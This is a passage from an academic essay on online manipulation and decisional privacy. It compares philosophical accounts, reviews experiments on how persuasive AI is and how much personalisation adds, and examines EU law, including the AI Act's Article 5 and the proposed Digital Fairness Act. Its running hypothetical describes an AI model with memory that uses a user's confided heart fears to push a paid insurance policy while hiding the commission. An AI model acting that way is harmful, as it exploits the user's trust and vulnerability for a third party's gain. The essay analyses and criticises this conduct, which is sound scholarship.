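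Susser and colleagues' wording allows for this, because they write that manipulation "can" lead people to act for ends or reasons that are not their own, not that it always does. They base their stronger claim, that manipulation always harms, on the damage it does to the decision-making process. How much autonomy people lose to online manipulation is therefore partly an empirical question, as Klenk and Hancock maintain.

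Lanzing avoids the conceptual version of the problem because she says that someone can violate a person's decisional privacy without any immediate loss of autonomy. She still needs to link the two. Her claim that users can no longer be certain whose reasons they are acting on is partly a testable claim about what users believe.

### Influence without a manipulator

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require manipulation to be intentional, which causes difficulties when software chooses how to influence people. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, the philosopher Joris Graff (2025) imagines Alice, a user of a social network called Sharely. One evening she sees photo after photo of friends at parties and grows unhappy about staying at home. An advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. Telos, the company that owns Sharely, trains its algorithm to maximise clicks and time on the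 site. The algorithm has learned that users like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

Graff considers three possible owners of the manipulative intention and finds problems with each:

- The company: philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and carefully managed public statements are poor evidence of them.
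- Its employees: each of them may truthfully say that they never foresaw the effect on someone like Alice.
- The algorithm: whether software can intend anything is too controversial to support a case for regulation.

He then discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, which focuses on the influence rather than anyone's state of mind. On their view, something can count as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in a certain way helps to explain why it happens. If Brandon had invited Alice to the concert without knowing she was feeling insecure, he would not have manipulated her, because he would have sent the same message anyway. Sharely meets this condition because it shows her the photos before the advertisement on account of that order's effectiveness.

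Graff thinks this is an improvement but objects that nobody can fully explain the output of a complex neural network. The objection seems weaker for a whole system than for a single advertisement, because Telos can know that its algorithm favours whatever gets clicks without knowing how it picked this concert for Alice.

Graff's alternative, the autonomy-risk view, does not depend on the influencer's intentions. On this view, influencing people online is wrong if it predictably puts their autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. A housing company is at fault if its building collapses on its tenants, whatever the company intended.

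Graff holds that autonomy involves both responding to good reasons and making choices that fit one's longer-term commitments. Alice had planned to spend her evenings learning French. One concert makes little difference, but a platform that targets her in the same mood week after week may keep her from ever learning it. A label explaining why she saw the advertisement might help her judge whether she has a good reason to go, but it would not necessarily protect her plan, so ending the secrecy would solve only part of the problem.

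Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can again reply that they assess manipulative practices by what a reasonable person should expect. This is close to a negligence standard and does not require finding an employee who planned Alice's evening. But they also state that the hiddenness must be intended, and they would have to relax that requirement to make full use of this reply. Careless influence fits Telos better. It still requires someone to have an aim, but it is enough that the company aims for clicks and does not care whether users have reasons to click.

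Decisional privacy concerns who has access to a decision, so it can be violated without any intention to manipulate. Sharely does not necessarily violate it, however, because users of a social network expect advertisements for concerts. Lanzing would have to argue that they are entitled not to have the network act on their insecurity, and she has made that argument for health but not for leisure. The psychiatrist's advertisement would be easier for her to object to, even if an algorithm had found the best hour for it without anyone planning this.

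### Power over whole populations

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar also deny that manipulation must be hidden, but their main complaint is that most critics focus on wrongs to individuals and so miss the larger problem. They conclude from the research they review that targeted advertising is unlikely to change what any one person does, and that people are harder to sway when more is at stake. They think someone whom an advertiser has nudged towards one brand over another has only a minor grievance.

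Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that will probably fail with any given person but reliably shifts a large group. Moving a group of voters by a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. They are most troubled that a few companies and their clients hold this power without legitimate authority to use it. Suspicion of manipulation alone also does damage, because citizens who believe others are under remote control have little reason to debate with them.

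Susser and colleagues can reply that they too describe a collective harm, because democratic institutions are supposed to reflect what citizens decide for themselves, and manipulation undermines those decisions. An average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. The psychiatrist's advertiser looks for the person and the hour at which resistance is lowest, and Benn and Lazar themselves treat the targeting of depressed users as an extreme case that may be unacceptable. So there are good grounds for keeping the complaint on behalf of individuals. But Benn and Lazar's point about power remains valid, because a company that disclosed all its methods could still have far too much influence over an election.

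Lanzing's account holds even if the effects are weak, because a company can violate decisional privacy with a recommendation that the user ignores. Her account of informational privacy is more open to objection. Benn and Lazar argue that behavioural data come from the interaction between a user and a service, so the user has no natural right to sole control of the data unless the data are sensitive in themselves. Individual refusal also achieves little, because a company may need data from only a fifth of a population to train a model that predicts sensitive facts about the rest. Benn and Lazar see nothing wrong in drawing an inference from properly obtained data, but accept that acting on the inference can be wrong. Lanzing could therefore concede much about control over data and still object to interference with users' decisions.

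Lanzing could not answer the question of power in the same way. If every user had knowingly let a platform into their political decisions, the platform would violate nobody's decisional privacy, but its owners could still swing an election. Her current project addresses structural injustice, which arises from institutions and unequal power and not only from individual wrongdoing. But the project is about discrimination by algorithms, and she has not presented it as a revision of her account of manipulation.

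## What the accounts imply for AI persuasion and EU rules

Lanzing assumes that persuasion gets stronger as it gets more personal. Her 2018 evidence came from tailored online health programmes. Benn and Lazar later doubted that targeted advertising changes what any one person does. Researchers can now test the assumption more easily with chatbots, because they can give a model personal data about some participants and withhold it for others.

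### Does personalisation make AI more persuasive?

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some opponents received personal information about the participant. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. For someone with an even chance of moving, this increase in odds would raise that chance to about 65%.

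The result compares personalised GPT-4 with humans, so although it seems to support Lanzing, it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of GPT-4 itself. Without personal information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Testing Lanzing's claim requires a direct comparison of the same model with and without the data.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worked on a much larger scale, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation mattered less, and *Tailored to you* (2026) describes its effect as small, even though the researchers tried three ways of adapting the arguments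 to a user's demographic data or initial opinions. The more effective methods got models to produce more information but also made their claims less accurate.

These experiments measured opinions, whereas Lanzing writes about what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Instructing a model to supply information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. The small effect of personalisation on political opinions is therefore weak evidence about its effect on behaviour such as taking evening walks or choosing insurance policies.

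*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) comes closer to Lanzing's concern, because it studied decisions that people made with an AI's help. The share of participants who reconsidered their decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2% when the AI adapted its advice to their context. Those who received the adapted advice felt more influenced but did not rate the AI any differently, and noticing the influence did not seem to help them resist it.

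AI can also be persuasive without tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 people in a fictional scenario they knew nothing about. Participants were more likely to follow an AI assistant than an expert, even when the assistant did not personalise its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions.

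*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that findings on personalisation conflict, and the extra effect of personalising probably depends on the task. This weakens one part of Lanzing's argument. The feedback loop she describes relies on personal data, but a company with a persuasive model may not need much of it to steer people. However, most of these experiments fix the topic and vary the argument. Companies also use data to decide whom to approach, about what and at what hour, as in the case of the psychiatrist's advertisement, and debates on an assigned topic do not measure the effect of those choices.

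If the effects are weak, the wrong that Lanzing describes is less serious but remains, because a company can violate decisional privacy without changing the person's decision. Effect size matters more in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, where a failed attempt may be a manipulative practice but is not manipulation. It also matters for the final step of Lanzing's argument, since interference that rarely works is a smaller threat to autonomy.

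### An assistant that recommends an insurer

Suppose Ines has spent several weeks telling an AI assistant that remembers past conversations about heart palpitations that frighten her. When she asks for help with her household budget, it recommends a supplementary health policy from an insurer that pays the assistant's owner for each new customer. "Strongly Recommended" predates such assistants, so any verdict on this case has to be inferred from Lanzing's view. But the case closely resembles her example of the algorithm that responds to a user's drinking by listing insurance policies.

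If the company hides the payment, both of Lanzing's conditions hold. The insurer has no proper place in a conversation about groceries and rent, and Ines cannot tell why the policy has come up. The company has violated her decisional privacy even if she ignores the suggestion. It has also violated her informational privacy, because she described her symptoms to get advice and could not reasonably expect the company to use them for sales.

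Suppose a label tells Ines who is paying and that the recommendation is based on her palpitations. Lanzing joins her two conditions with "and", which suggests there is no violation if either one is unmet. But her definition of decisional privacy suggests there still is one, because telling Ines who is interfering is different from asking her permission. The definition is the better guide, because Lanzing also objects to the boss who openly comments on an employee's children. On this reading, the label is not enough, and the company would have to ask Ines beforehand and let her refuse without losing the assistant.

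The label matters more on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account. While the payment is secret, the company exploits both Ines's fear and her assumption that the assistant is impartial. If she buys the policy as a result, the company has manipulated her. A complete label removes the secrecy, so the company no longer manipulates her. A label that disclosed the payment, but not that the assistant had waited until she reported a sleepless night, would leave part of the influence hidden.

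Some participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* felt the influence and still reconsidered, which suggests that a label could satisfy the hidden-influence test and have little effect on what Ines buys. A label might still work better than a vague sense of being influenced, because learning that an adviser earns a commission gives people a specific reason for distrust.

### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

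The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Its Article 5 bans a short list of practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits marketing or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
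- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Hiding the insurer's payment could well count as a deceptive technique, and Ines might buy a policy she would otherwise have declined. But a superfluous policy that costs her €20 a month is unlikely to meet the last condition, significant harm. The harm could be significant if she gave up better cover to pay for the policy and then could not afford heart treatment. If the company discloses the payment, it is also hard to show that the technique was deceptive.

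Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The technique need not be deceptive. Fear about one's heart is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, but severe depression might count as a disability. The psychiatrist's advertisement is therefore more likely to fall under this ban than the insurer's recommendation, though a regulator would still have to establish the harm.

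DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) records that the Commission published draft guidance on these bans on 4 February 2025, two days after they took effect. The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), followed in July and does not bind the courts. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidance covers physical, psychological and financial harm and requires the provider or user of a manipulative system to intend that harm. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act, which refers to the "objective, or the effect" of a technique and whose recitals state that intent to cause harm is unnecessary. If that reading were right, courts would again face Graff's problem of finding someone who intended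 the influence.

### Platforms, shops and AI agents

Other EU laws do not require significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This is much closer to what Lanzing, like Susser and colleagues, objects to, because the wrong is the effect on the user's decision.

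Two further articles deal with recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria they use to rank content and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court applied these rules in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, whose board includes Lanzing. It ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. Meta said it would appeal.

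None of this is likely to help Ines. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private conversation with an assistant does not do. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. SVR Verbraucherfragen's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from the German government's expert council on consumer affairs, cites Article 25 as an example of unclear law because it is uncertain which cases the article still covers.

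Consumer law gives Ines more protection. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats a practice as misleading if the company conceals its commercial purpose, the context does not make that purpose obvious, and the concealment is likely to affect a purchase. The hidden payment is therefore probably already unlawful, whether or not the policy harms her. But a clear label would usually be enough for the company to comply with this directive, so consumer law is closer to the hidden-influence test than to Lanzing's.

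On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and the rules would apply a year after the final text enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. Article 12 would prohibit traders from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. The Digital Services Act already prohibits online platforms from doing this.

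Article 12 could change the conclusion about the insurer. If a paid recommendation counts as an advertisement, and remembering Ines's palpitations counts as profiling, the company could not use her symptoms to select the policy, even if it labelled the recommendation as paid. Nobody would have to prove harm or secrecy. This is the closest of these provisions to Lanzing's claim that some parties should have no part in decisions about health, but it protects only sensitive categories of data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which Article 12 does not include.

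The proposal also covers AI agents that can conclude contracts for their users. If an agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, Article 26 would require the agent to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user had allowed it to buy things without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by two lawyers at William Fry, describes this as a duty of loyalty. But Article 26 excludes financial services, so an agent would have to tell Ines about a commission on vitamin pills but, under this article, not about one on health insurance. The exclusion may exist because insurance law has its own disclosure rules for intermediaries, but those rules apply only if the agent's provider counts as an intermediary.

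### Should the law wait for significant harm?

Under both philosophical accounts, the hidden recommendation would be wrong even if Ines ended up with a good policy at a fair price. Article 5 of the AI Act would not prohibit it. There are sensible reasons for the difference. Companies need to know in advance what could cost them 7% of their turnover, and the Act's recitals state that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A ban based on Lanzing's definition would leave regulators to decide what interference people are entitled to expect, a question she does not settle. A ban on every hidden influence could prohibit a cafeteria from putting fruit at eye level.

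The experiments expose a weakness in the Article 5(1)(a) threshold, which requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Based on the figures in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, roughly 35 of every 59 people who reconsidered after personalised advice would probably have done so without it, and nobody can tell which ones. A regulator could show that the system changed decisions across a group but would struggle to show that it changed Ines's. The Act mentions harm to groups, which might allow an authority to add up many small losses. But a test for harmful individual decisions is poorly suited to Benn and Lazar's worry about slight shifts in a whole electorate.

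Critics also complain that EU law prohibits manipulation without defining it. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act defines the term, and the proposed Article 10 reuses the wording of the Digital Services Act. The Commission's guidance on the AI Act helps a little. According to Privacy World's summary, it describes manipulative techniques as those that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or other factors that make people susceptible to influence. This resembles the definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, but ordinary nudges also exploit biases, so the description doesn't distinguish them from manipulation.

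A list of banned practices avoids some of this difficulty. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, argued for one in a policy brief, and the Commission's proposal lists ten deceptive designs. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the list, which includes fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The last of these bans might cover an assistant that kept bringing up the insurance policy after Ines had declined it, but probably not one that mentioned the policy once, when she was most afraid.

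A high threshold is defensible for a ban that carries very large fines. That does not mean lesser interference should be lawful, and the Digital Services Act and consumer law already prohibit some of it without requiring proof of significant harm. The more serious gap is in coverage, since the law on platforms does not fit private conversations and the proposed rule on paid agents leaves out insurance.

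### Which remedies fit which account?

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call for less digital surveillance, more doubt about whether personalisation benefits users, and greater public awareness of how online influence works. "Strongly Recommended" contains no legislative programme, so readers can again only infer what Lanzing's argument would support.

Both accounts favour less surveillance, and Lanzing also considers surveillance wrong in itself. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that reducing surveillance would not be enough, and that a regulator worried about how strongly AI influences people would also have to examine what companies train their models to do.

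Doubt about personalisation is consistent with Lanzing's question about whose interests the advice serves, but her argument does not require suspicion of all tailored advice. An assistant that remembered Ines's palpitations and reminded her to see a doctor would be using the same data for the purpose she gave it for. Article 38's feed without profiling is less precise, because it removes useful tailoring along with the commercial kind, but it does address Lanzing's complaint that people can often escape the steering only by leaving the service.

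The two accounts differ most over how much it helps to make people aware of influence. If influence is wrong because it is hidden, informing people addresses the problem directly. Lanzing has reason to expect less from this, because she thinks it unfair to make individuals responsible for a political problem. So does anyone who accepts the findings of *Annie, Are You Okay?*. Article 27's explanations appear in terms and conditions, which Lanzing considers a poor basis for consent.

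Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes a similar complaint about the Digital Fairness Act. The proposal largely requires companies to provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered but rejected turning these features off by default for everyone, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in.

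Ines's case raises the same choice of default. Lanzing's definition covers only unwanted interference, so it does not support a ban on insurance offers to people who would welcome them, which Article 12 might impose. It supports a rule that keeps paid recommendations out of conversations about health until the user asks for them, and that lets her keep using the assistant if she never asks. Article 26 would protect Ines less even if it covered insurance, because it requires her confirmation only after she has received the insurer's offer.
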